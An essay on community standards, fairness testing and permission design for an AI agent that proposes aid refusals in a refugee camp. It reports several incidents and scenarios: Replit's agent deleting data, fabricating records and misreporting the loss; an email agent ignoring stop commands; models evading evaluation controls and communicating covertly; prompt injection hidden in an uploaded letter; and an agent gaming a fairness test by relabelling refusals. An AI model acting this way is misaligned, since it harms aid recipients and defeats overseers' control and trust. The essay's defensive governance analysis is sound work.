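| Total | 760 | 25 | 3.3% |

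The agent is about six and a half times as likely to wrongly refuse an eligible family that speaks the minority language as any other eligible family. If it refused both groups wrongly at the lower rate, it would turn away two or three eligible minority-language families a week instead of 15.

Total accuracy doesn't measure any of this. The agent got 960 of its 1,000 proposals right, or 96%. If the provider then fixed all 15 wrong approvals, accuracy would rise to 97.5%, but the 15 minority-language families would still go without cash. Fixing those families' 15 wrong refusals instead would also raise accuracy to 97.5%, so a donor who saw only the accuracy figures couldn't tell the two updates apart.

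A gap this large is very unlikely to be an accident. If 25 wrong refusals fell at random on the 760 eligible families, 15 or more would hit the minority-language group less than once in 100,000 tries. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. Read strictly, the requirement allows no gap, but an agent that made 25 wrong refusals without regard to language would still show some gap against the minority in about half of all tests. If the test permitted a gap of three percentage points, that agent would fail only about 3% of the time. But three percent of the 143 minority-language families is about four families a week, and an agent that discriminated against that many could pass. Statistics can describe this trade-off but can't settle it, so residents should choose the margin themselves, with it shown to them as a number of families.

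The requirement also includes the word "because", so the aid organisation has to check why families are refused. Minority-language families might face more refusals because they arrived recently and have fewer papers. One way to check is to give the agent the same application twice, changing only the language or the spelling of the name, and see whether the proposal changes. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) recommends matched prompts of this kind across languages, with results tracked by language, and cites reports that models' factual accuracy and safeguards can be weaker outside English. But if the families lack papers because the registration office had no interpreter, the agent would pass this test even though their language is still the reason for the refusals. The organisation therefore needs both the matched test and the count by group.

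It also needs real applications in the camp's own languages. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025), which tests how models classify text about human rights violations, warns that prompts can carry subtle bias across languages even after people check the translations. The paper has little coverage of African and Indigenous languages, which many camps would need.

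### What software can enforce

Software can enforce some parts of the camp's community standard by blocking an action regardless of what the model writes. Other parts can only be given to the model as instructions, and some need a person to apply them.

| Requirement | Software can enforce | The model can only receive as an instruction | A person must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the file before a refusal | The payment system ignores a refusal without a caseworker's approval | Set out the evidence for and against refusing | Whether the evidence justifies refusing |
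| No extra refusals because of language | Every registry search includes listed spelling variants; a failed test blocks the agent's release | Don't treat unfamiliar phrasing as a sign of dishonesty | Whether two spellings belong to the same family |
| Reasons and a week to appeal | No refusal goes out without a reason and an appeal date | Explain the reason in plain words | Whether the reason is true and the family can follow it |

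Software is good at checking things with a definite form, such as a date, a permission or an empty search result, so it can enforce some rules that might otherwise be instructions to the agent. The rule about failed searches could be a line in the agent's prompt, which the model may fail to apply, or the software could block any refusal that follows an empty search. Blocking the refusal in software is safer, as the deletions by Replit's coding agent illustrated.

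But software can check only the form of many requirements. It can check that the reason field isn't empty, but an uninformative entry such as "criteria not met" would pass. It can record that a caseworker opened a file, but not that she read it. An aid organisation that converted the whole standard into software could prove that it had complied even if families noticed little difference.

### From residents' words to requirements

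Four recent studies each cover part of the process of turning values into tests, although none tested a deployed agent. Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026) studied the start of this process in *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* by asking people in Los Angeles County about a proposed phone app that would estimate a property's wildfire risk, partly from photographs taken by residents. The app existed only as sketches of its screens, with no trained model, so objections could still change what it would do. Thirty residents answered a survey between December 2025 and March 2026, and seven of them also took part in a 90-minute online town hall.

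The team looked for patterns in the answers, grouped them under a value, summarised the evidence, wrote one or more design requirements, and noted what might happen if developers ignored them. For example, 18 of the 28 people who answered a question about concerns chose privacy or data security, and one wrote "Maybe selling my info to insurance companies". The resulting requirements include a plain-language data policy that users see before they upload a photo, and controls for viewing and deleting what the app has stored. The full chart, called the AI Value Map, covers nine values. Residents can use it to trace a requirement back to the answers behind it, or to see that an answer did not lead to a requirement.

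The researchers wrote the requirements, and nobody has tried them in a working app. The sample also has a serious gap, because no respondent lived in Altadena or Pacific Palisades, which were hit by the January 2025 fires that prompted the study. The map also leaves out the numbers that are difficult to set. For example, one requirement is to evaluate the app across neighbourhoods and housing types before making claims about fairness, but it sets no limit on how much performance may differ between them. The camp would be in roughly the same position if it adopted the language requirement and never chose a margin.

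### From requirements to a checklist

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, developed a usable test, but for image generators rather than agents. They wanted to know whether people found AI-generated pictures of important objects from their own culture acceptable. In hour-long online workshops, 27 participants discussed pictures of six objects. Ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK discussed a guide cane and a braille notetaker, while nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala discussed objects such as a drum and a racing boat. The researchers turned the reasons participants gave into rubrics, or checklists of yes-or-no criteria, and a picture had to meet every criterion to pass.

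The participants had knowledge that was missing from a rubric written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model. When the researchers had it write a rubric for a braille notetaker, the rubric required a display for visual feedback, which a blind user can't see. Some of the participants' choices also depended on preference as well as knowledge. Real notetakers have either a standard or a braille keyboard, but blind participants preferred pictures of those with braille keyboards, which show more of their tactile culture.

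A similar checklist would suit the camp's refusal letters. Does the letter name the rule the family failed to meet? Does it give the last day to appeal? Is it in the family's language? Residents could write and correct such a list without knowing how a language model works.

Handling disagreement as Johnson and colleagues did would be risky in the camp, though. They left out criteria that participants strongly disagreed about, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape, and they acknowledge that this can reproduce dominant views. If most speakers of the camp's main language saw no need for translated letters, the language criterion would be dropped as contested, even though it is the one the minority needs most.

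### Letting a model apply the test

The camp's agent proposes about 1,000 refusals a month. Checking that many letters by hand takes time, so the aid organisation might use another language model as a judge. Johnson and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge 300 new pictures, 50 of each object. Its verdicts matched a human's on 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object.

Like the camp's 96%, these totals overstate the system's accuracy. The human passed only 8% of the braille notetakers, so a judge that failed every picture would have matched the human on 92% of them, compared with GPT-4o's 82%. Failing everything would also have beaten GPT-4o on three other objects. The human passed none of the racing boats, while GPT-4o passed 17%. GPT-4o agreed with the human 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether a picture showed valid braille. Many of the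 criteria it handled badly were highly important to participants.

A judge may also be worse in some languages than in others. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested the safeguards of two models in 10 languages with a third model as judge, and had people annotate the answers to find the judge's mistakes. The aid organisation would need to have people check the judge in each of the camp's languages, or the judge could make the same error that the test is meant to catch.

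Another option is to train a judge model on one community's ratings. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes an attempt with three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. Each had already built a library of 400 photographs that showed how its members wanted to appear. A designated leader from each organisation then rated AI-generated pictures from 1 to 5, with a target of 300 ratings, and the researchers trained a separate model, called a community scorer, on each leader's ratings.

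The researchers compared the scorers with the leaders' ratings of new pictures using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and about 0 when they are unrelated. The three scorers reached 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50. These results were clearly better than those of the same model without the training, but the lead over the best off-the-shelf measure was too small to rule out chance. In a simulated filter, the scorers let through 20% to 50% of the pictures the leaders considered bad, compared with 95% to 100% for the untrained model. The scorers also rejected 10% to 31% of the good pictures.

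Three hundred ratings take fairly little work, which matters for small communities that developers rarely pay to consult. But a scorer gives only a number, so residents can't object to one part of it as they could to a line in a checklist. It also depends on one person's ratings, which can be inconsistent. When the leader of the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments rated pictures a second time, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately. With error rates like these, a model judge in the camp could help people choose which letters to check, but it shouldn't be used to certify that the agent meets the standard.

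### Keeping the test attached to the agent

A test run once before launch gives little protection after the next update. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a participation ledger, a machine-readable record that links what people contributed to what changed in the system. In the camp, an entry might link a resident's complaint that clerks misspell names to the resulting change, such as a list of spelling variants, and to a test that anyone can repeat on later versions of the agent. The result of every run would go into the same record.

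The ledger can also contain what Mushkani calls capability vouchers, which authorise a community representative to request or pause one function of a system, or to set conditions for its use. If an update failed the language test, the residents' representative could use a voucher to pause the agent's work on refusals until the provider fixed the problem. Participation credits would let the organisation pay residents again when a test they contributed catches a later fault.

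For a voucher to be enforceable, the aid organisation that accepts it would have to build the pause into its own release software or write it into its contract with the provider. Otherwise the provider could still replace the model behind the agent, and the ledger would only record that residents had objected.

Mushkani has not tested the ledger in a live system. The evidence is documents from four participatory urban planning projects, plus a check that sample entries fit the proposed data format. None of the four sets fully traced contributions to specific changes, and three gave no terms for paying participants. These projects made participation central to their work, so ordinary deployments probably keep worse records. The documents support the case for a ledger, but they can't show whether organisations would obey one.

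### What an indicator leaves out

Some values lose part of their meaning when they are turned into indicators. For *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, which seek to repair harm rather than punish it, and held a focus group with six of them. They then turned six principles into 12 questions about a model's answers. One principle is that violence creates more violence. A question based on it checks for restorative language and the absence of words such as "punishment" and "should", but a model could avoid every such word and still recommend something punitive. Wang and colleagues recognise that the values overlap and can't each belong to a single principle. They had not yet rated any models when they published the questions.

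The camp would have the same difficulty with dignity. A checklist can require that a letter address the family by name and accuse nobody of lying, but it won't detect that a mother had to explain her income in front of her neighbours. Trust is even stranger to measure, because more of it isn't always better. In Los Angeles, 76.7% of respondents rated the wildfire app as somewhat or very fair across neighbourhoods, although no app existed. An aid organisation shouldn't want minority-language families to trust an agent that wrongly refuses one in ten of them.

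An agent can also meet an indicator without producing the intended outcome. Suppose an update makes the agent mark 13 of the 15 wrongly refused minority-language families "incomplete" instead of "refused". Their share of wrong refusals falls from 10.5% to 1.4%, slightly below everyone else's, and the agent passes, but the 13 families still have no cash. A provider could cause this unintentionally by adjusting the agent until it passes, since changing the label may be the easiest way to pass. The gap between the groups would also close, without helping anyone, if the agent wrongly refused 65 of the other eligible families instead of 10.

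Holmes and colleagues use the term "brittle proxies" for measures that drift away from what they should represent. A better indicator here would be the number of eligible families who have no cash after a fixed number of days, whatever label the agent gave them. The organisation could set a maximum for each group and for the gap between groups. This count requires following live cases, so testing the agent before use can't replace monitoring it afterwards.

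Any single number can still mislead. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) proposes pairing every aggregate score with at least one evaluation in which affected people define what counts as evidence and success, such as a close study of a few deliberately varied individual cases. In the camp, residents and caseworkers could follow several consenting families from application to payment, and would soon notice an application stuck at "incomplete". In the pilot of *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system for evaluating language models by a community's own tasks and definitions of success, details from community members led to findings that transcripts alone could not provide. This evidence is early, and a pilot can't show that such findings would change what a deployer does.

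Standards can also clash. To count refusals by language, the aid organisation has to record which language each family speaks, and in some conflicts that reveals which side a family belongs to. Residents who want equal treatment may also not want anyone to keep such a list.

Hosseini and colleagues ran into a similar conflict. Some residents hoped the wildfire app's reports would help them keep their insurance, while others feared that insurers would use the reports against them. The researchers responded by letting residents export their own reports but keeping the app disconnected from insurers by default. This works because each household can choose for itself. The camp has a harder problem. If many minority-language families keep their language private, the count no longer shows whether the agent treats them fairly. The organisation could record language only for the test cases, with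 consent, but then it couldn't repeat the count on live cases. The camp's residents would have to decide which risk they prefer.

Tests go out of date just as community standards do. If new arrivals speak a language that isn't in the test cases, the agent can keep passing even though the test no longer covers everyone the agent affects. Similarly, Johnson and colleagues say their guide-cane rubric, which came from people in the UK, might look different if people in Tanzania had written it.

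One remedy is to record what each test covers. *LLJ Cards* (2026), which guides people who use language models as judges, recommends documenting what a criterion should capture, how the test measures it, where the measure falls short and whose values it applies. It also advises users to consider whether a criterion still fits before reusing it elsewhere. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) adds that evaluators should disclose choices such as the source language and who the raters were, and that affected communities should help define the criteria.

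For the camp's test, the record could list the languages, the eligibility rules and the version of the model. A pass would then expire when any of these changed, and caseworkers would prepare the refusals themselves until the agent passed again. Monthly model updates would make this expensive, so the aid organisation would benefit from a contract that sets how often the provider may update the model and who pays for the retest.

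## Dividing authority between the agent and the person

An agent that passes every test of how it prepares refusals may still be able to issue one on its own. The tests measure the quality of its proposals, but what happens to a proposal depends on what the agent can do in the aid organisation's systems. The agent remains an assistant only as long as it cannot carry out its proposals itself.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the full text of the Singapore guidance, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can affect, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it chooses its own steps. The camp's agent could have a lot of autonomy within a small action-space. It might try any spelling and check the documents in any order, yet have no way to refuse anybody. An aid organisation can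 therefore leave final decisions to its caseworkers without scripting every step the agent takes.

### Reading, drafting, proposing and committing

Four permissions cover most of what the agent does: reading records, drafting in a workspace that no other system uses, proposing an outcome to a caseworker, and committing changes. Permission to commit lets the agent change a record that people or systems act on, such as the status field that the payment system reads.

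What the agent may read should depend on where it can send information. IMDA treats an agent that can only read a database as less risky than one that can change it, but an agent that can read the whole registry and also send messages could reveal where people are hiding. If the agent checks a name against another organisation's database, that organisation may learn from the search that the family has applied for cash.

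An agent's right to propose becomes a right to commit if silence counts as consent. Suppose the agent's proposed refusals took effect whenever no caseworker objected within two days. In a busy week, the agent would be deciding cases. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a safe fallback for when no reviewer answers in time, which usually means blocking the operation. Blocking works for a refusal if the application then goes to another caseworker, but it works less well for a payment because it leaves a family without money.

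### Limits outside the model

Huang's essay, which recounts the Replit deletion, also describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to delete and to do nothing until she agreed. According to Huang, the agent's memory system dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting messages in bulk and ignored her stop commands until she ended the process by hand. She had meant to give the agent only the right to propose deletions, but it was also able to commit them without her approval.

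IMDA recommends using access controls to block an agent from calling a tool, rather than prompts that tell it not to. In the camp, if the agent wrote a request to set a family's status to "refused", the harness would pass the request to the registry with the agent's credential, a digital key that identifies it. The registry would check which fields that key can change, find that the status field is not among them, and return an error. The family's record would stay the same regardless of what the model had misread or forgotten.

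The rules for deciding which cases need a person require the same protection. A fraudster could hide a sentence in an uploaded letter telling any AI that reads it to treat the case as routine, and a model that sorts cases by risk might follow that instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. AWS therefore advises organisations to sort cases with fixed rules. A model's assessment can be one input, but a rule must recheck it.

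Limits outside the model can fail too. Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist and consultant, writes in the Mail & Guardian that OpenAI's models got around their intended controls during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicating through an unauthorised message board. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now available in the South America (São Paulo)* (2026) advertises security at a layer "that agents can't bypass", but AWS is describing its own product.

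The incident gives an aid organisation a reason to try to break through its agent's limits before launch, as IMDA recommends. For example, someone could sign in with the agent's key and try to refuse aid to an invented family. The incident doesn't show that a cash-aid agent would try to break out, because the agents involved were taking part in a hacking evaluation.

### Narrow permissions and a separate key

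Tsipursky wants every public-service agent to have a documented "authority budget" that lists the records it may read, the changes it may propose, the companies that may receive information, and the decisions that need an official. In his hypothetical case, a pensioner's biometric check fails, and an agent instructed to reduce duplicate claims might change her identity status or close her file before anyone investigates. He argues in the Mail & Guardian that an assistant for retrieving documents should never gain the power to suspend a grant just because it can access the database.

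Permissions can also be temporary. IMDA recommends that they generally cover a limited task or session, that the agent be unable to pass them on, and that they never exceed those of the person who granted them. The camp's agent could receive access to one family's file and lose that access when it submits a proposal. A mistake or an attack would then expose one file instead of thousands.

Limiting an agent to the person's own permissions isn't enough. Caseworkers can refuse families, so an agent that works through a caseworker's account can refuse them too. The agent needs a separate account with fewer rights than hers, which also makes it possible to tell from the log which of them did what. Computer use agents, which operate a screen and keyboard as a person would, need the most care. If a caseworker has signed in on her laptop, such an agent could click the approval button for her.

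AWS describes one way to separate the final act from the agent's work. When the workflow reaches an approval step, it pauses and issues a token, a code that identifies the pending decision. An approval application shows the case to the reviewer and, once she decides, returns the token with her answer so that the workflow can continue. The application holds the credentials for this step. In the camp, it should be the only software with a key that can write "refused". It should also lock the proposal when the caseworker opens it, so that the agent can't change the text before she submits her decision.

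### Which decisions to keep for people

One common criterion is whether someone can undo the action. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to move, with one that sends emails to outsiders. In aid, correcting a record may not undo its effects. A caseworker can change "refused" back to "approved" in seconds, but the family may already have gone a week without food or taken on a debt. A deployer that considers only the database could classify almost every action as reversible.

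IMDA reports that Dayos, a business software company in Singapore, scored each type of internal IT request before giving any to an agent. The scores reflected how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

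This scheme is sensible for an IT department but would need some changes for aid. An employee whose password reset fails will complain within minutes, while a family wrongly refused aid may assume the refusal was correct. The question about feasible review can also lead to opposite conclusions, because an organisation with nobody free to check refusals could either let the agent issue them unchecked or stop using it for them. Where an action affects someone's access to aid, a shortage of reviewers should count against assigning that action to the agent.

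CDAC Network's SAFE AI Framework has a stricter rule based on the "cost of error", meaning the human, financial, legal or other significant consequences of a wrong output. If that cost is low and the use is internal, staff may act on the output with proportionate review, such as spot checks. If the cost is not low, the output is only a recommendation for a human expert to evaluate, so anyone who wants the agent to act alone has to justify it.

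A wrong refusal in the camp clearly does more than minor harm. The harm from approvals is less obvious, but wrong approvals use up the budget, and asking a poor household to repay the money could cause hardship. Under the rule, the agent can therefore recommend a refusal or an approval but not decide on either. The residents' standard is looser, since it requires a person to read the file only before a refusal.

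The rule still depends on who estimates the cost and how far ahead they look. A failed name search costs nothing by itself, but it can lead to a refusal three steps later. Cost also doesn't account for a refused family's claim to reasons and a fair hearing, which holds even when the sum is small. An agent that closes the family's file takes those away along with the money. For that reason too, decisions that affect a person's rights should stay with people, whatever the courts require.

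### How existing systems divide the work

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, gives developers two ways to involve a person. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* explains both using an agent that books employees' leave. With user confirmation, the agent shows the employee the request and carries it out only if the employee confirms. With return of control, the agent hands the request to the surrounding application, where the employee can edit the dates before the application submits it.

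Return of control suits a refusal better than user confirmation does, though the screens may look similar, because the agent never needs the power to carry out the refusal. With user confirmation, the agent has that power and the pause restrains it. The weakness of return of control is that a person can change a request after the agent has checked it. In AWS's example, an employee with five days of leave left requests three, the agent checks the request against the balance, and the employee then changes it to 100. The booking system must therefore check the final figure, and the camp's payment system would likewise have to check any amount that a caseworker edits.

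In both patterns, the person who approves an action is usually the one who made the request. AWS recommends its token-based workflow where reviewers have a separate role and answer later, as the camp's caseworkers do. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* states that Bedrock Agents closed to new customers on 30 July 2026 and recommends moving to AgentCore. Any platform still requires a choice between having the agent execute an approved action and having other software do it.

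Singapore's framework offers a scale of human involvement, from a person approving every action to a person only observing, with approval at significant or critical steps in between. Of the case studies IMDA includes, Bank of Singapore's is the closest to the camp. The bank's system reads customers' financial documents and drafts a memo on where their wealth came from. It starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it, and it makes no decisions about accepting customers. Human reviewers check the income analysis during the process and approve the final memo. The case study describes the design but gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

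The International Rescue Committee (IRC) has used AI in a setting much more like the camp. Its Signpost service gives people in crises local information and connects them with social workers. In early AI pilots, responses met the organisation's quality standards about 75% of the time, and staff productivity rose by nearly 70%. Staff had to review the responses before sharing them, which was essential if about one in four fell short. These figures are the IRC's own, and it doesn't explain how it measured them.

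The International Rescue Committee (IRC) has since built a platform for agents with narrow roles and defined limits, like those in a job description. The agents have been piloted in eight countries. They support frontline staff and, in some contexts, deal with users directly, so Signpost is no longer only an assistant for staff. The IRC says the pilots showed a need for systems that answer directly only once they have proved reliable. That seems reasonable, but an agent must prove reliable at the particular task it will perform. An agent that reliably explains which documents a family needs may not be reliable at judging whether the family qualifies.

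### A permission table for the camp

These criteria give the camp's agent the following permissions:

| Action | The agent's right | Who commits it | Limit in the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an application | Read | Not applicable | One file at a time, until the agent submits its proposal |
| Search the registry | Read | Not applicable | Shows only the details needed for eligibility and duplicate checks |
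| Write a refusal letter or a request for documents | Draft | Caseworker | The agent has no tool for sending messages |
| Correct a name or merge two records | Propose | Registry clerk | The registry keeps the old versions |
| Approve an application | Propose | Caseworker | Only the approval application can write the outcome |
| Refuse an application | Propose | Caseworker who has read the file | As above, and the letter must include a reason and an appeal date |
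| Mark an application "incomplete" or leave it waiting | Propose | Caseworker | Applications without an outcome go to a caseworker after a set time |
| Pay a family | None | Payment system, after approval | The payment system rejects the agent's key |
| Change the eligibility rules or its own permissions | None | Programme head, with residents' agreement | Requires a separate administrator account |

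The agent shouldn't correct names alone, even though the work looks clerical, because the registry serves every family and a wrong correction could make two households look like one. The agent also can't refuse applications, and the row for incomplete applications prevents it from effectively refusing one by delaying it.

The limits in a table like this can weaken after launch. A clerk who keeps approving the same kind of correction may want a button that allows it permanently. AWS accepts such standing approvals for routine operations if each covers a narrowly defined action, leaves a record and can be withdrawn. It warns against approving every future operation of a given type, because that removes human oversight from the whole class. In the camp, a standing approval for all refusals due to missing documents would give the agent a right to commit, even if the table still listed its authority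 as "propose".

### Deciding while only recommending

An agent with these permissions could still determine what happens to many families, for example by ranking them. Suppose a budget cut leaves enough money for 700 payments in a week when the agent proposes 750 approvals. If caseworkers go down its list until the money runs out, the order determines which 50 families get nothing, although the agent never proposed refusing them. The organisation could prevent this by having ordinary software sort the list using a rule residents have agreed on, such as the date of application or the number of young children.

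The agent can also influence a decision by leaving facts out of a summary. It might write "no registry match, income undocumented" and omit a clerk's note giving another spelling of the family's name. A caseworker who relied on the summary would be deciding from facts the agent had selected. CDAC Network describes systems whose outputs "quietly drop people from lists", and nobody checks the source because everything seems to work.

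Summaries are hard to avoid, because few people can make good decisions from pages of raw logs. IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and clear, and AWS recommends highlighting the key factors while keeping the full record available. Someone has to choose those factors, and the camp could do so in advance and have software, not the model, fill in the spellings searched and the documents received. The caseworker would still need to open the file, as the residents' standard requires.

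Defaults can have a similar effect. If the form opens with "refuse" already selected, the caseworker can accept with one click but might have to write a justification to change the outcome. That difference in effort adds to people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion. A fairer form would start with no outcome selected and require a reason for either choice.

An agent can also reach an outcome through small steps that each look reasonable. In the camp, a clerk might approve the agent's proposal to correct the spelling of a family's name. The corrected name resembles one in another household's record, so the agent proposes merging the two records, and a second clerk agrees. The merged household already receives cash, which makes the new application look like a duplicate. A caseworker then approves the refusal because the registry supports it. None of the three people who approved these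 steps has considered whether these are two families.

Huang illustrates this problem with the Replit incident of July 2025. The agent deleted the executives' records, invented 4,000 user records to cover the damage, and wrongly told the entrepreneur that the data was unrecoverable. Huang argues that the entrepreneur had authorised a task, building on a database, while the agent chose one operation at a time. Each operation seemed plausible, and none triggered a hard stop.

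The case fits the argument only partly. Huang, reporting secondhand, describes the operations as unchallenged but doesn't say that the entrepreneur approved each one. The agent's permission to delete records also explains the loss more simply, so the incident is better evidence for restricting commit rights than for the danger of accumulated approvals. The camp's merged households are a harder problem, because correcting names and removing duplicates are both legitimate work.

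Huang reports one remedy from Google DeepMind researchers, who propose assigning a task only if software can verify the outcome. This suits code that must pass a test but not eligibility decisions, since an organisation that could verify the right answer automatically would hardly need the agent's proposal. The camp could instead have software compare the records at the start and end of each case. Before a refusal, the caseworker would see that the registry held two households on Monday and now holds one, and every change in between. Any series of steps that leaves a family with less aid would count as a refusal, whatever the individual steps were called.

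### The case for giving the agent more authority

All these restrictions take time, so people wait longer for aid. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) notes that people expect public services to be fast and simple. The group's members think agents could bring value, but they also warn that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. Tsipursky argues for tight permissions but also wants faster adoption, because agents might help overstretched civil servants reduce backlogs.

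In the camp, the case for more autonomy is fairly strong for approvals. If waiting for a caseworker delays each payment by three days, the 735 families whom the agent rightly proposes to approve each week wait a combined 2,205 days. In return, the caseworkers might stop some of the 15 wrong approvals. The case is weaker for refusals, because delaying a correct refusal withholds no money the family was due, while checking can save 25 eligible families from losing their aid. The organisation could therefore consider paying the agent's approvals automatically and having a person decide every refusal.

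The cost-of-error rule seems to forbid this, but an organisation can reduce what an error costs. It might pay only the first week automatically and have a caseworker check the file before the second payment. A wrong approval would then cost one weekly payment, which the organisation could promise not to reclaim. Whether that cost is low depends on how scarce money is. If the budget is fixed, 15 wrong payments could still leave 15 eligible families without cash.

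Automatic approvals would also help some groups more than others. At the error rates found in the camp's language test, about 98% of eligible families outside the minority-language group would get their money at once, compared with about 90% of those within it. The rest would wait for a caseworker to notice that the agent was wrong. As long as review of refusals didn't slow down, nobody would be worse off than if everyone waited, but the gap between the groups would grow.

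An agent given authority too quickly may repeat the same mistake across hundreds of cases before anyone sees a pattern. A funder might also treat the agent's speed as a reason to employ fewer caseworkers, and the agent's authority would then be difficult to withdraw because nobody could take over the work. Existing deployments suggest a more gradual approach. Dayos, for example, plans to reconsider its most restricted actions only after safeguards have worked in real environments.

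Before giving the camp's agent the right to commit approvals, the aid organisation would need to know how often the agent had been wrong in live cases, for each language group. It would also need to ask the residents, because they agreed to an agent that prepares applications for caseworkers, and some might prefer to wait three days for a person's decision.

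## Choosing which actions a person must approve

The camp's agent can only propose actions, so caseworkers must review all 1,000 of its proposals each week. They have 3,600 minutes between them, or 3.6 minutes per proposal, which may be too little for a useful review. The aid organisation could instead let the agent carry out some proposals without review and give caseworkers more time for the rest. It would then have to decide which proposals a person must see.

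### How an approval gate works

Suppose the agent finds no registry entry for a family and proposes a refusal. An approval gate would typically handle the proposal like this:

1. Software gives the proposal a risk score, say from 0 to 100. An empty registry search and a large household might each add points.
2. The software compares the score with a threshold. Below the threshold, the proposal goes ahead without a person.
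3. If the score reaches the threshold, the software pauses the case, and the agent can do nothing more with it.
4. A caseworker sees the proposal, the evidence for and against it, and what will happen to the family if she approves.
5. She approves, changes or rejects the proposal. The software records her decision, her reason, what was on her screen and how long she had the file open.

Lowering the threshold catches more errors but sends more harmless cases to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this trade-off in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a second model replaces the user's approval. Low-risk actions such as reading files skip the check. For the rest, a fast filter with instructions to block when in doubt stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower check of the actions the filter flagged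 cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test on, so the miss rates are rough.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes three ways besides a score for a case to reach a person. Developers can require review of certain actions in advance, the agent can ask for help when it is uncertain, or the software that coordinates the work can bring in a person when it detects a pattern such as unusual behaviour or rising costs. In the camp, a fixed rule could send every refusal to a caseworker whatever its score, the agent could ask her about an unfamiliar spelling, and the software could halt all refusals if their number doubled overnight.

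The fixed rule matters most for refusals. An agent that has searched for a misspelled name may have no sign that anything is wrong, so it won't ask for review. A pattern of such errors takes many cases to appear, and by then some families have lost their money. The residents require a person to read every file before a refusal, which in effect sets the threshold for refusals at zero. Their standard doesn't say how long that person should spend on each file, or how much attention approvals should get.

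### Where a minute of review does the most good

One way to compare review plans is by the harm they are likely to leave behind. For each case, the aid organisation multiplies the chance that the proposal is wrong, the cost of that error, and the chance that review misses it. It then adds up the results:

Expected harm = Σ (chance of error × cost of error × chance that review misses it)

If nobody reviews a case, the chance of missing an error in it is 1. The number assigned to each kind of error only has to reflect how bad that error is compared with the others, so it doesn't have to be an amount of money.

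The camp's calculation needs two more assumptions, both with invented figures. The first is that a 12-minute review catches 90% of errors and a 3.6-minute review catches 40%. Twelve minutes isn't generous, since Mitchell and colleagues expect a person approving an agent's work to assess each decision as an expert would, understand the agent's plan and draw on scattered sources. The second assumption is that residents consider a wrongful refusal ten times as bad as a wrongful approval.

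| Weekly plan | Wrongful refusals left | Wrongful approvals left | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 25 | 15 | 265 |
| All 1,000 applications, 3.6 minutes each | 15 | 9 | 159 |
| All 250 refusals and 50 random approvals, 12 minutes each | 2.5 | 14.1 | 39.1 |

Both review plans take 3,600 minutes. In the quick review of everything, caseworkers miss 60% of the errors, which leaves 15 of the 25 wrongful refusals and 9 of the 15 wrongful approvals. The harm is 15 × 10 + 9 = 159. In the careful review of refusals, they miss 10% of the wrongful refusals, or 2.5 a week. The 50 random approvals contain one wrongful approval on average, and the caseworkers catch it nine times out of ten, so an average of 14.1 wrongful approvals remain. The harm is 2.5 × 10 + 14.1 = 39.1.

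Careful review prevents 50 times as much harm per minute on a refusal as on an approval, because a refusal is five times as likely to be wrong and a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm. With these weights, careful review of refusals would still be slightly better if it caught only 43% of errors instead of the assumed 90%.

The choice of weights can change which plan is better. If both errors counted equally, the careful review of refusals would still have the lower, and so better, score, at 16.6 against 24. But a donor who thought a wrongful approval three times as bad as a wrongful refusal would score that plan at 44.8 and the quick review of everything at 42, and would prefer the quick review. The donor and the residents could agree on every fact about the agent and still disagree about which files the caseworkers should review. The community standard should therefore set the weights,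 since they determine how the caseworkers spend their time.

The careful plan also serves the camp's language requirement better. Of the 25 families the agent wrongly proposes to refuse, 15 speak the minority language. If caseworkers catch errors equally well in every language, quick review leaves nine of these 15 without cash. That is 6.3% of eligible minority-language families, compared with 1.0% of other eligible families. Careful review reduces these shares to about 1.0% and 0.2%. Eligible minority-language families are still about six and a half times as likely as others to be left without cash, because review removes the same proportion of errors from both groups and doesn't make the agent any fairer.

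Reviewing the 50 randomly chosen approvals mainly helps the organisation estimate how often the agent's approvals are wrong. It prevents very little harm directly. After ten weeks, the caseworkers would have read 500 approvals and found about nine errors. If a risk score chose 50 files that looked more suspicious, the caseworkers would probably catch more errors, but the organisation would learn little about the other 700.

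Those 700 approvals are a weakness of the plan because they take effect without anyone reading them. A caseworker could sign them all in bulk, but her signature would not show that she had reviewed them. It would be more honest to make the payments automatically, if the residents agreed to that.

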